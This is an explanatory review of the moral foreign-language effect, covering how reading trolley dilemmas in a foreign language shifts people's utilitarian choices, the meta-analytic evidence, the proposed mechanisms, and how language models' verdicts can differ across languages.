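# How the language of a moral dilemma changes human and AI verdicts

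## Moral dilemmas, translation and what it means to change only the language

People asked whether to kill one person to save five say yes more often when they read the question in a language they learned later in life than when they read it in the one they grew up with. This pattern is called the moral foreign-language effect. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) reported it in two experiments, and psychologists still disagree about its cause. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show a pattern that looks similar. A model may give different verdicts on the same dilemma in English and in Chinese translation. Judging whether the two patterns are related first requires knowing what a researcher changes by changing "only" the language, which is usually more than one thing.

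### The two dilemmas

The cases come from philosophy. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another, with five men working on the first and one on the second. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one. She asked why, then, a judge may not frame an innocent man and have him executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages, when this would also save five people at the expense of one.

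Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the decision to a passer-by instead of the trolley's driver. In the switch dilemma, the driver has fainted, and the trolley will kill five people unless a passer-by at a switch diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the passer-by is on a footbridge over the track, next to a man heavy enough to stop the trolley. Pushing him in front of it would kill him but save the five. Both are sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would save several others. Most people accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the man, even though each act would kill one person and save five.

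These dilemmas are worded more carefully than a summary suggests. For *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) gave people in New York and Boston a footbridge dilemma in which the man on the bridge is a workman with a heavy backpack. A note adds that the bystander is too light to stop the trolley by jumping, and that there is no time to remove the workman's backpack. Without that note, a reader could reasonably look for a third option. A translation that makes the note unclear therefore poses a different problem, and researchers could not tell this from the answers.

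Psychologists also needed a way to sort dilemmas like the footbridge from dilemmas like the switch. Greene et al. (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, counted a dilemma as personal if the action could reasonably be expected to cause serious bodily harm, the harm would fall on a particular person or on members of a particular group, and it did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. Everything else was impersonal, including a case about keeping the money in a lost wallet. They called the distinction a "first cut", and in 2009 Greene and colleagues proposed a narrower idea, personal force, which is present when the agent's own muscles generate the force that hits the victim. Pushing the man with a pole involves personal force, but dropping him through a trap door by remote switch does not, because gravity supplies the force (though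 the trap door case would presumably still be personal by the 2001 criteria). Personal dilemmas, then, are those in which someone harms the victim by direct force, as on the footbridge, and impersonal dilemmas are those without it, as at the switch, although older lists of dilemmas do not always fit this distinction neatly.

### Labels for answers

Accepting the harm because it saves more lives is called the utilitarian choice, and refusing it, in line with a rule such as "do not kill", is called the deontological choice. The names come from two families of moral theory. Utilitarians hold that people should always do what produces the most welfare overall, counting everyone equally, while deontologists hold that some acts breach a duty even when they would have the better result.

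Someone who would push the man is not necessarily a utilitarian. They have set aside one rule in one odd situation. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) point out in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* that the same person may hold strict views about lying or property and put family well ahead of strangers, which no strict utilitarian could accept. An egoist with no interest in anyone else's welfare might push too.

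Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, also describe two confounds in yes-or-no dilemmas. The first is that the question puts two moral considerations at opposite ends of one scale, so a person who says yes may care a lot about saving the five or may care little about the rule against killing. The second is that yes always means acting, so a person who dislikes intervening will say no for reasons that have little to do with killing. To illustrate the second confound, Gawronski and Ng reverse the footbridge dilemma. The man is already falling into the trolley's path, where his body will stop it, and you could grab his arm. The norm of protecting him now requires action, while saving the larger number requires doing nothing. Someone who would neither push him in the original nor grab him here seems more averse to intervening than committed to moral rules.

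When people make more utilitarian choices in a foreign language, we can't tell from the count alone whether they care more about outcomes, care less about moral rules, or are less reluctant to intervene. Likewise, calling a model's verdict "utilitarian" describes its output and isn't evidence that the model holds a moral theory.

### Native, foreign and translated

A native language is one a person grew up with. A foreign language is one learned later, usually at school. Many bilingual people grew up with both of their languages, so researchers have to check participants' backgrounds. Costa and colleagues excluded volunteers who had grown up with the supposedly foreign language, and in one experiment they also excluded Spanish speakers who had spent more than ten months in an English-speaking country. Nativeness means whether a language is native or foreign to whoever is answering, so it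 depends on both the reader and the language. English, for example, is foreign to a student in Barcelona and native to one in Chicago.

Proficiency, meaning how well someone knows the language, is a separate matter. Researchers typically ask participants to rate their own reading, writing, speaking and listening on a short scale, and add questions to check that they understood the story. Self-ratings are imprecise, because people with the same ability may rate themselves differently. But some check is essential, because a reader who misses the word "only" in "the only way to save them" is answering a different dilemma. Proficiency might also change the size of the effect in people who understand every word. *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* (Kirova, Tang and Conway, 2023) reports a study, designed partly around that possibility, of Russian speakers who had learned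 English.

The standard check on a dilemma's translation is back-translation. One translator turns the English into Spanish, for example, a second who has not seen the original turns the Spanish back into English, and the researchers compare the two English versions and correct the Spanish where they differ. Costa and colleagues back-translated their materials. Others use lighter checks. For *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, one researcher wrote the Spanish versions and two other native speakers proofread them.

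Back-translation is better at catching factual errors, such as a missing workman or a switch that has become a brake, than changes in tone. "Shove" and "push" can both be translated as the same verb and come back as "push". A skilled second translator may also fix a clumsy Spanish sentence while translating it back into English, so the English version doesn't reveal the problem.

The question at the end of the dilemma is probably the easiest part to mistranslate. Even researchers working in English word it differently. Greene et al. asked whether the action was "appropriate", Greene and colleagues later asked whether it was "morally acceptable", and Kahane and colleagues asked whether, from a moral point of view, you should do it. These are different questions. Thomson noticed that everyone she asked thought the driver may turn the trolley, while only some thought the driver must. A translator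 who picks a word closer to "allowed" or one closer to "right" is choosing between those questions, possibly without noticing.

### How a model comes to answer in many languages

A language model uses the text it has so far to compute what text is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. It becomes multilingual because the collection contains many languages, though in very unequal amounts. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes most leading models as trained predominantly on English text, which reflects Western norms and assumptions. The Hindi portion, for example, is smaller and differs in content because different people wrote it about different things.

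In a second stage of training, people or other models evaluate a model's answers, and developers use this feedback to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The feedback may also cover some languages better than others, and behavior trained in English may not carry over to Hindi.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. The input language, in which the model is given the dilemma, can therefore differ from the reasoning language, in which it writes out its reasoning. Ordinary tests change both at once. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) vary them separately by having a model read a dilemma in English and reason about it in Chinese, or the reverse. They caution that the written reasoning is output like any other text, and that controlling its language is not the same as controlling what the model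 computes internally.

A model has no native language in the ordinary sense, because it didn't grow up anywhere. The nearest equivalent is the language that dominates its training text, and any comparison with people depends heavily on how good a substitute that is.

### Which language, whose language, or which text

Suppose a psychologist takes a class of English-speaking students who have learned Spanish and randomly assigns half of them to read the footbridge dilemma in English and the other half to read it in Spanish. More of the students who read it in Spanish agree to push. Because the assignment was random, a systematic difference between the two groups of students is unlikely to explain the result. Something about the Spanish version made the difference, but this experiment doesn't show what it was.

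Spanish in particular might have changed the students' verdicts. A language can bring to mind the norms of the societies that speak it, and Costa and colleagues considered whether reading Spanish might nudge people towards the common good because Spanish-speaking societies tend to be more collectivist than English-speaking ones. Or the verdicts might have changed because Spanish is foreign to these students, in which case French or Korean would have had the same effect. Or the Spanish text might differ from the English one in what it means or how it sounds, in which case the students responded sensibly to a different dilemma. The third possibility is a translation artifact, a change in verdict caused by a change of meaning, tone or emphasis that translation introduced.

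Testing more students from the same class will not help, because for them Spanish is always the foreign language and always comes with the Spanish text. The remedy is a crossed design, in which each of two languages is native for one group and foreign for the other. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review chapter, recounts how researchers in the field cross languages where they can for this reason, with the second of the 2014 experiments as its example. The layout, with letters where the results would go, is this:

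| | Dilemma in Spanish | Dilemma in English |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers of Spanish | *a* (native) | *b* (foreign) |
| Native speakers of English | *c* (foreign) | *d* (native) |

Let each letter stand for the percentage of utilitarian choices in that cell. Write $F$ for the number of percentage points that reading in a foreign language adds, and $L$ for the number that the English version adds compared with the Spanish one, whoever is reading. Moving from the native to the foreign language then gives, for the two groups,

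$$b - a = F + L, \qquad c - d = F - L.$$

The psychologist with one class has only the second equation, which is not enough to solve for two unknowns. With both groups, adding the equations and halving the result gives $F$, and subtracting the second from the first and halving the result gives $L$. Even if Spanish speakers are generally more willing to push than English speakers, this does not affect the calculation, because each difference is measured within one group.

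Suppose, hypothetically, that the English speakers go from 20% in English to 35% in Spanish. If foreignness is responsible, the Spanish speakers should also rise by 15 points when they switch to English. If the Spanish version is responsible, they should instead fall by 15 points, because they are switching away from it.

The algebra has two weaknesses. The first is that it assumes $F$ is the same size in both groups. If the Spanish speakers know English less well than the English speakers know Spanish, their foreign-language effects may differ, and $L$ will include that gap as if it were a difference between the languages. The estimate of $F$ is then an average of the two effects, which is less of a worry. The second weakness, which matters more for models, is that $L$ combines the effects of the language and the translation, because everyone who reads in Spanish reads the same Spanish text.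 A crossed design can therefore isolate the effect of foreignness, but it cannot distinguish the influence of Spanish from that of a badly chosen Spanish verb. Distinguishing them requires varying the wording while keeping the language fixed.

A test that gives one model a dilemma in English and in Chinese fills a single row of such a table. If the verdict changes, there are three candidate explanations. The first is translation artifacts, meaning that the translation altered the dilemma and the model responded to the difference. The second is cultural content in the training data, meaning that writing in each language reflects its writers' moral views and the model reproduces those views when it works in that language. The third is an analogue of the human effect, meaning that a language that is scarce in a model's training shifts its verdicts as a foreign language shifts a person's, whichever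 language it is.

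## How large the foreign-language effect is in people, and when it appears

Costa and colleagues' founding study of the moral foreign-language effect included a crossed design like the one above and found a very large effect. Most later studies have found a smaller effect, and several have found none.

### The original experiments

Costa and colleagues first tested the footbridge dilemma alone. Their 317 participants, most of them students, had started learning their foreign language at age 14 on average and rated their skills in it at around 3 out of 5. Each person was randomly assigned to read the story, with a cartoon of the scene, in their native or foreign language. 20% said they would push the man when they read it in their native language, compared with 33% in the foreign language.

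| Native language | Foreign language | People | Would push, native | Would push, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | English | 80 | 0% | 7.5% |
| English | Spanish | 112 | 28% | 44% |
| English | French | 107 | 20% | 33% |
| English or Spanish | Hebrew | 18 | 10% | 75% |

Every group said yes more often in the foreign language, but the Hebrew learners' result should count for almost nothing because there were only 18 of them. Their 65-point gap fits one of ten people saying yes in the native language and six of eight in Hebrew. Costa and colleagues attributed the gap to the group's small size. When they excluded the group, 21% of the remaining participants said yes in their native language and 31% in the foreign language, a difference that was barely significant at the usual 5% level.

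Costa and colleagues dropped 41 people who had misunderstood the story, but only the foreign-language packets contained the comprehension check. The exclusions therefore removed the least careful readers from the foreign-language group only. The two groups were no longer quite the ones formed by random assignment, and it's hard to say in which direction this would shift the result.

Experiment 2 was larger, with 725 students, of whom 397 were native Spanish speakers who had learned English and 328 were native English speakers who had learned Spanish. Each student answered both the footbridge and the switch dilemma in either their native or their foreign language. On the footbridge, 18% would push in their native language and 44% in their foreign one. Language made almost no difference on the switch, where 81% would divert the trolley in their native language and 80% in their foreign one.

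The footbridge results fill in the table from the previous section:

| | Footbridge in Spanish | Footbridge in English |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers of Spanish | 19% (native) | 47% (foreign) |
| Native speakers of English | 40% (foreign) | 18% (native) |

Using the foreign language added 28 points for the Spanish speakers and 22 for the English speakers. In the earlier notation, the effect of foreignness is $F = (28 + 22)/2 = 25$ points, and the effect of using the English version rather than the Spanish one is $L = (28 - 22)/2 = 3$ points. With samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce an $L$ of 3.

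If the collectivist norms associated with Spanish were responsible, the Spanish speakers' figure would have fallen in English. It rose, which rules out a purely cultural explanation, at least for these two languages, though culture could still contribute a few points to $L$.

Costa and colleagues also considered whether people struggling with a foreign language might answer at random, which would pull any low percentage up towards 50%. The switch results count against this. For random answers to raise the footbridge figure from 18% to 44%, about four in five foreign-language readers would have had to answer at random, and the switch figure would then have dropped from 81% to about 56%. The foreign-language readers did not seem confused either. In a subgroup of 455 students who also took a three-question reasoning test, 60% of those working in the foreign language got at least one answer right,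 compared with 47% in the native language.

The lack of change in the switch dilemma is harder to interpret. A foreign language may change verdicts only where someone must use direct force. But 81% already say yes to the switch, which leaves little room for the figure to rise, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge this possible ceiling effect.

The evidence is weaker than it would normally be with 725 people, because all the students in a given classroom worked in the same language. The classes ranged from psychology to criminology to architecture, and students who share a class and a subject probably resemble one another. The number of independent observations is therefore somewhere between the number of classrooms and the number of students. The 26-point gap is too wide to be explained by these similarities, but its margin of error is larger than the standard calculation gives.

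### What the pooled studies add up to

A meta-analysis combines many studies into one estimate, usually expressed as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Suppose people rate how willing they would be to push, and *g* is 0.23. A randomly chosen foreign-language reader would then give a higher rating than a randomly chosen native-language reader about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

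The overall estimate of 0.23 comes from Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*. They also converted yes-or-no results to the same scale, which puts the footbridge result at 0.298 in Experiment 1 and 0.585 in Experiment 2. Converted back to percentages, an effect of 0.23 would raise the share of people willing to push from 18% to about 28%, compared with 44% in Experiment 2.

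There are three other estimates. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi and Russo, 2021) pooled 47 experiments, 38 of them on moral choices. *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral when judged* (Bialek, Milczarski and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting effect on utilitarian choices as 0.22. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) looked only at yes-or-no answers to moral dilemmas and confirmed an effect in personal ones. The widest pool mixes moral dilemmas with problems about risk, such as choosing between a certain and an uncertain medical program. Its result is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of one answer in the two languages. A ratio of 1.34 would raise a 20% share of utilitarian choices to about 25%.

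| Pool | What went in | Size of effect | Does proficiency matter? | Other moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circi and Russo | 17 studies, 47 experiments (38 moral) | *g* = 0.22 for moral choices | No | Similarity of the two languages matters |
| Stankovic and colleagues | Yes-or-no answers to moral dilemmas | Effect in personal dilemmas | Yes, for self-rated reading | Also examined immersion and language similarity |
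| Zhu and colleagues | 19 articles, 97 effects, 9,672 people | *g* = 0.23 overall, 0.32 personal, 0.11 impersonal | Not among the factors tested | Type of dilemma matters; sex and language family do not |
| Moral and risk problems together | 15 articles, 91 experiments, 13,886 people | Odds ratio 1.34 | No | None found, including personal against impersonal |

These numbers are so much smaller than the one that made the effect famous partly because they average over different things. Zhu and colleagues included impersonal dilemmas and judgments of everyday behavior as well as cases like the footbridge. For personal dilemmas alone, their estimate is 0.32, about the same as in Experiment 1. Later work has failed to match the result of Experiment 2. A study that launches a field is more likely than most to have produced a high estimate, because a modest result would have prompted fewer follow-up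 studies.

Many later results are close to zero or negative. For example, Franziska Čavar and Agnieszka Tytus gave 60 people six personal dilemmas, for which Zhu and colleagues list six effects ranging from −0.36 to 0.13. Across all the personal dilemmas in the list, individual effects range from −0.82 to 1.18.

The average is not reliable to two decimal places. The list contains the footbridge result of Experiment 2 three times, once for all 725 students and once for each language group, which gives the largest early result extra weight. Some of the low entries may also be too low. Zhu and colleagues list two experiments by Joanna Corey and colleagues as 0.00 and −0.12, but *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024), a review of 57 experiments, counts both as significant effects on personal dilemmas. If these are errors, the first raises the average and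 the second lowers it, and around 0.3 still seems a fair estimate of the effect on personal dilemmas.

The evidence for an effect is less clear in impersonal dilemmas. Zhu and colleagues report no effect in their abstract, but their analysis gives an effect of 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.20, which excludes zero. The effect was 0.05 and not significant when people could only answer yes or no, and 0.27 when they used a rating scale. A ceiling effect would produce roughly this pattern, because someone who would divert the trolley in either language gives the same yes-or-no answer but can still move from a 5 to a 6 on a scale. However, only eight of the effects come from rating scales, and four of those come from Evy Woumans and colleagues, whose work other researchers cite as evidence that people judge wrongdoing more mildly in a foreign language. The rating-scale result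 may therefore partly reflect leniency about wrongdoing in general.

Gawronski and Ng consider it a serious possibility that the foreign-language effect is simply small and unreliable. They describe a meta-analysis in which the effect appeared only for personal dilemmas, and even there fell below the conventional benchmark for a "small" effect.

### How much results vary, and whether the nulls are missing

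The average effect is a poor guide to what the next study will find. In the pool of 91 moral and risk experiments, about 73% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a similar new study should fall 95% of the time, runs from an odds ratio of 0.29 to 6.11. With that range, a native-language figure of 20% could become anything from about 7% to 60% in a foreign language. If the true effects follow a bell curve on the usual logarithmic scale, about a third of such studies would have no effect or a reversed one.

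Publication bias could make even the average too high, because journals have tended to prefer studies that find an effect. One check is to plot each study's effect against its precision. Without such bias, small, imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the average, but in this pool the least precise studies report the largest effects, and imprecise studies with null or reversed effects are missing. Egger's test, a formal test of this asymmetry, was far from significant, but that is weak reassurance because the pool contained only published journal articles and the test can easily miss bias when studies differ this much.

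Unpublished studies provide another check, and their results are mixed. Zhu and colleagues included three master's theses from Chinese universities. Two contain effects above 1.1 on personal dilemmas, although one of these also has two experiments with effects just below zero. The third, on everyday moral judgments, has four effects between −0.29 and 0.05. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues considered three papers that had not been peer reviewed, and one met their criteria. It reported no effect on the footbridge dilemma among highly proficient bilinguals and a non-significant trend among less proficient ones.

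The best protection against this bias is a registered report, for which a journal reviews a study's plan and commits to publishing the results whatever they are. Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete's *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* is a registered report with two preregistered studies. Participants gave an initial decision on each dilemma and rated how right it felt. They could then reconsider before giving a final decision and rating their confidence in it.

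Using a foreign language did not change people's choices in either study, but it did change how they arrived at them. In the first study, participants using the foreign language took longer to decide, felt less sure of their initial answer, reversed it more often and ended up less confident. In the second, which used different sets of dilemmas, the effects on confidence depended on the set and on how well people knew one language relative to the other. In both studies, people who felt less sure of an initial answer spent longer reconsidering it and were more likely to reverse it.

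A count of utilitarian choices would miss all of this, because the total stays the same if about as many people switch from no to yes on reflection as from yes to no. The result also fits the wide prediction interval. Two null studies don't overturn an average from dozens of experiments, but these two used a format that gives null and positive results the same chance of being published, unlike most of the earlier experiments.

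### How well people know the language

Costa and colleagues noticed in Experiment 2 that the effect was larger in people who knew the foreign language less well. They split the students at the average self-rated skill. The share willing to push was 32 percentage points higher than among native-language readers for students below that average, and 20 points higher for those above it. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the result is tentative.

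Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues reviewed 57 experiments from 11 articles. They converted each sample's average self-rated proficiency to a scale from 0 to 100%, and classed scores below 70% as intermediate and the rest as high. On personal dilemmas, nearly 85% of the experiments with intermediate speakers found a significant effect, compared with about half of those with highly proficient speakers. On impersonal dilemmas, most experiments found no significant effect at either level. A rare exception was an experiment by Susanne Brouwer, whose participants listened to the dilemmas instead of reading them.

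The contrast between 85% and a half is suggestive, but counting significant results is a crude way to compare effects. An experiment can miss a real effect because it tested too few people, and the count treats a result just short of significance the same as a reversed effect. The 57 experiments also come from only 11 articles, so they are less independent than they might seem. None of the samples had low proficiency, so the review can't show what happens among beginners, who might fail to follow the story.

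The meta-analyses disagree about whether proficiency matters. Stankovic and colleagues found that people who rated their foreign-language reading more highly were less likely to make the utilitarian choice. Circi and Russo found that proficiency made no difference, and it also made none in the pool that included risk problems. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the analyses that found no effect used an average across all language skills, whereas Stankovic and colleagues looked at the skill the task required. That is plausible, since someone who speaks haltingly may read a dilemma without trouble.

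A second reason for the disagreement is that a meta-analysis of this kind uses only one average per sample. If every sample mixes strong and weak speakers, the averages will be close together and a real difference between individuals will barely show. Self-ratings make that difference even harder to detect, and 86% of the studies in the proficiency review relied on them alone, using scales that varied from study to study.

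Comparisons within single studies avoid the problem of averages, and they mostly support the original analysis. Kirova and colleagues concluded that both proficiency and comprehension matter to the effect in Russian speakers of English. In *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues (2024) also found a larger shift in less proficient speakers. The effect seems likely to shrink as people get better at a language, but it is less clear whether it disappears, because about half of the experiments with highly proficient speakers still found it.

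### People who grew up with both languages

If the effect depends on one language being foreign, it should vanish in people for whom neither language is. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, tested this in Mallorca, where Catalan and Spanish are both official and people use both at school, in the media and in daily life. Their 52 students spoke Catalan as their first language and had learned Spanish at an average age of about two and a half. Each student answered 16 dilemmas, eight in each language. Eight of the 16 were personal and eight were impersonal. No student saw the same dilemma twice, but each read the personal version of a story in one language and its impersonal version in the other.

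The students gave the utilitarian answer 46% of the time in both Catalan and Spanish. The odds ratio for language was 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.18. From a starting point of 46%, that interval rules out a shift of more than about six points in either direction. It therefore excludes an effect of the average size that Zhu and colleagues found, which would be about 11 points from the same starting point. The study did detect other differences. Students were more willing to accept harm in impersonal dilemmas (53%) than in personal ones (39%), and those who scored higher on a questionnaire measure of meanness accepted it more often in both languages.

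Flexas and colleagues did not preregister the study, and they gave the consent form and spoken instructions in Catalan, which may have kept Catalan in the students' minds throughout. Catalan and Spanish are also very similar, and about three-quarters of their vocabulary is related. Circi and Russo found little or no foreign-language effect when the two languages were similar, but Zhu and colleagues found no such difference when they compared pairs from the same language family with pairs from different families. A null result from Mallorca could therefore come from early learning, from similarity or from both.

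Wong and Ng (2018), in *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals*, tested 86 students in Singapore who had begun learning English and Chinese, two dissimilar languages, before the age of three. Half read ten dilemmas in English and half read them in Chinese, and all rated their willingness to act from 1 to 7. Their ratings did not differ overall between the languages.

Wong and Ng did find that the more dominant people were in the language they read, the more sharply they separated personal from impersonal dilemmas. The dominance score combined a person's history with the language, use of it, skill in it and attitude towards it. The most dominant quarter rated impersonal harm 1.52 points more acceptable than personal harm, compared with 0.68 points for the least dominant quarter. This looks like a milder form of the foreign-language effect, but the difference might come from the languages or the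 translations instead of from dominance, because 20 of the 21 people in the most dominant quarter read the dilemmas in English and 16 of the 21 in the least dominant quarter read them in Chinese.

Regional languages in Italy complicate the idea that learning a language early protects against the effect. Many Italians grow up speaking a regional language such as Venetian with family and friends, alongside Italian. Michele Miozzo and colleagues nevertheless found more utilitarian choices on the footbridge dilemma in the regional language, with effects listed by Zhu and colleagues as 0.29 and 0.37. Peressotti and colleagues found that regional and foreign languages weaken people's resistance to causing harm in similar ways. Venetian is close to Italian and is not foreign to its speakers in the ordinary sense. Unlike Catalan in Mallorca, however, it is spoken mainly at home and in informal company.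 So "foreign" may not quite describe the feature of a language that produces the effect.

### Wording, and judgments of what other people do

Small changes in wording can also change the size of the gap. In Nebrija University's *How speaking in a second language directly affects your moral judgement*, researchers summarizing their own work report that people gave more deontological answers when asked whether they would "kill" the man rather than "push" him, but only in their first language. If that holds generally, a study that asks about killing will find a larger foreign-language effect than one that asks about pushing, because "kill" lowers the share of utilitarian answers only in the native language. The researchers say their studies confirm the effect but show a complicated picture.

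In experiments by Corey and colleagues, as Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues summarize them, the foreign-language effect persisted when participants could sacrifice the man by pressing a button. It also persisted among intermediate speakers when the question was whether they would let five people die, but a similar question produced no effect among highly proficient speakers.

All of these studies ask people what they would do, but Bialek and colleagues asked what people think of someone who has already acted. They interviewed 103 native speakers of Chagga, a local language in Tanzania, and presented the stories in either Chagga or Swahili, the national language, which the participants had learned informally. In the stories, a herd of wildebeest is stampeding towards five people. A man either guides the herd towards a single villager or asks an unsuspecting person to make a loud noise, which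 draws the herd to that person.

People who heard the stories in Swahili rated the man 1.15 points more moral on a 10-point scale, and about one point braver. Bialek and colleagues had expected a larger effect in the more direct case, where the man uses someone as a lure, but found no sign of one, perhaps because neither story involves direct force. Both stories are impersonal dilemmas in the terms used here, so the result is another hint that ratings can reveal an effect where yes-or-no answers have not.

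The study extends the evidence beyond classrooms and languages learned at school, but several gaps limit what it can show about the effect of language. It had no native Swahili speakers for comparison, so it fills only one row of the crossed table. A single interpreter translated the stories, and nobody independently checked the translations. Bialek and colleagues did not measure how well people knew Swahili or preregister the study. They compare their result with that of Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues, who studied the Hadza, another Tanzanian people, and found a 6.2% increase in willingness to sacrifice someone when the dilemma was in a foreign language. The confidence interval ran from just below zero to 12.8%, which is compatible with either an effect of ordinary size or no effect.

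Another problem is that participants rated only a man who chose to sacrifice someone. If people are more lenient about all wrongdoing in a foreign language, they would rate him more favorably without caring any more about the five he saved. Bialek and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, citing Woumans and colleagues on milder judgments of moral transgressions. Wong and Ng also cite experiments by Janet Geipel and colleagues in which people judged transgressions and bad intentions less severely in a second language. No one in those experiments had to choose between one life and five, so a shift towards utilitarian thinking can't fully explain the foreign-language effect.

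The evidence for this leniency is uneven. In Zhu and colleagues' list, four experiments by Geipel and colleagues on everyday wrongdoing, with between 48 and 78 people each, mostly found effects between 0.5 and 0.7. Two experiments by Costa and colleagues on how people weigh intentions and outcomes, with 708 and 667 people, found effects of 0.04 and 0.01. Larger effects in smaller studies are a common warning sign that the effects are inflated, although the two teams did not ask quite the same question. For everyday moral judgments as a whole, the pooled effect is 0.12, and its confidence interval includes zero.

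## Why a foreign language changes people's moral choices

Psychologists have proposed four main explanations for the moral foreign-language effect. People who read a dilemma in a foreign language may guess because they understand it less well, feel less strongly about the harm, think harder, or have more trouble recalling moral rules. Each of these could make people more willing to push the man off the footbridge, so counting how many would push can't show which explanation is right. Telling them apart requires cases where they predict different results.

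### Poorer comprehension and guessing

Guessing by people who only half understood the dilemmas doesn't seem to explain the footbridge result in the second experiment by Costa and colleagues. Enough guessing to produce that result would also have lowered the switch figure considerably, but that figure barely changed.

Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, built a check for guessing into their experiments. Italian students read the two trolley dilemmas in Italian, English or German, along with an easy question about whether to travel by bus or train. In Italian, 13% approved of pushing the man, compared with 40% in the foreign languages. Suppose a share $g$ of the foreign-language readers guessed and the rest answered as they would have in Italian. Then

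$$0.40 = 0.13(1-g) + 0.50g, \qquad g = \frac{0.27}{0.37} \approx 0.73.$$

With 73% of them guessing, agreement on the travel question would have dropped from 87% to about 60%. It was 92%.

People who don't understand the question might tend to say yes rather than guess, which would raise the footbridge figure without lowering the others. If about a third of the foreign-language readers in the 2014 experiment had said yes regardless of the dilemma, that would account for the footbridge result, but it would also have raised the switch figure from 81% to 87%. *Our Moral Choices Are Foreign to Us* (Corey, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2017) reports such a rise in one experiment, from 74% in Spanish to 87% in English. In three later comparisons, however, the switch figure fell by 7 points, fell by 3 and rose by 2, while the footbridge figure rose each time.

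The effect seems to be larger among people who understand the foreign language less well. Corey and colleagues had the English readers translate ten key words and phrases from the dilemmas, such as "divert" and "heavy weight". Of those who scored below the median, 56% would push the man, compared with 33% of those who scored above it and 19% of the students who read in Spanish. The gap between 33% and 19% just missed statistical significance. Poor vocabulary may account for a good part of the effect in some groups, but probably not for all of it.

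### Weaker emotion

Costa and colleagues favored an emotional explanation based on Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, in which people refuse to push the man because the idea upsets them, and agree only if a more deliberate weighing of lives overrides that reaction. People learn their native language while parents comfort and scold them, but they usually learn a foreign one in a classroom. Catherine Harris and colleagues found that childhood reprimands such as "Don't do that!" produced a weaker skin response in a foreign language than in a native one. If a foreign language makes pushing the man less upsetting, more people should agree to do it. The switch is supposed to be less upsetting already, so verdicts on it should change little.

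Geipel and colleagues tested this with 152 students in China, who read the dilemmas in Chinese or English and then rated how upset, worried and sad each one made them, on a scale from 1 to 7. In Chinese, 10% accepted pushing, compared with 22% in English, while about 57% accepted the switch in either language. Distress was half a point lower in English (4.88 compared with 5.38), as the emotion account predicts. But it was lower by about the same amount for both dilemmas, and only the footbridge verdicts changed.

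Distress also did not explain the change in verdicts. Students reading in English rated pushing 1.4 points more permissible, again on a scale from 1 to 7. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect acts through a third variable, put the contribution of distress between −0.09 and 0.11 points. The students found the switch slightly more distressing than the footbridge, the reverse of what the theory assumes.

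This is good evidence against a simple version of the account, though the students rated their distress only after giving their verdicts. Someone who has just refused to push may feel calmer than someone who has just agreed to divert a trolley onto a man. A later study, cited by Kirova and colleagues, supports the account. People used more emotionally charged words to justify their decisions in their native language, and this difference helped explain their choices.

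In another experiment, Geipel and colleagues compared a mild case with a harrowing one. In the mild case, a person in need finds a rich man's wallet and must decide whether to keep the money. In the harrowing one, a parent must decide whether to smother a crying baby whose noise will lead soldiers to everyone in hiding. Reading in English instead of German made keeping the money seem significantly more acceptable but had no significant effect on judgments about smothering the baby. The researchers took this as further evidence against the emotion account.

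However, the shifts were nearly the same, at 0.52 points for the wallet and 0.45 for the baby. A test found no difference between them, but with only 72 participants, the experiment could easily have missed one. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the effect depends on emotion.

Bodily measures haven't settled the matter either, partly because working in a foreign language can itself be stressful. *Why Using a Foreign Language Changes Our Choices* (Hayakawa, 2017) describes an experiment in which people's pupils widened more, a sign of arousal, when they spoke a foreign language. But language had no effect on heart rate in Hayakawa's own experiments on gambling and buying. Hayakawa did find that people pictured scenes less vividly in a foreign language, and that this partly explained their different choices. A reader who can't clearly picture the man falling may be less horrified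 at the thought of pushing him.

Miozzo and colleagues found in 2020 that Venetian speakers made more utilitarian choices in Venetian than in Italian. This result is harder to explain with the emotion account, because people learn Venetian in the kind of setting that should give words emotional force. Either Venetian is less emotional for these speakers than that setting suggests, or something else about the language produces the effect.

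Emotional distance could also come from the characters. A Spanish student who reads about five people in English may picture foreigners and care less about them. Corey and colleagues therefore told students whether the five were Spanish or American. Reading in English instead of Spanish raised the share who would push the man off the bridge from 15% to 27% when the five were Spanish, and from 19% to 36% when they were American. The two increases did not differ significantly. The new wording did not specify the man's nationality, so students still had to imagine him for themselves.

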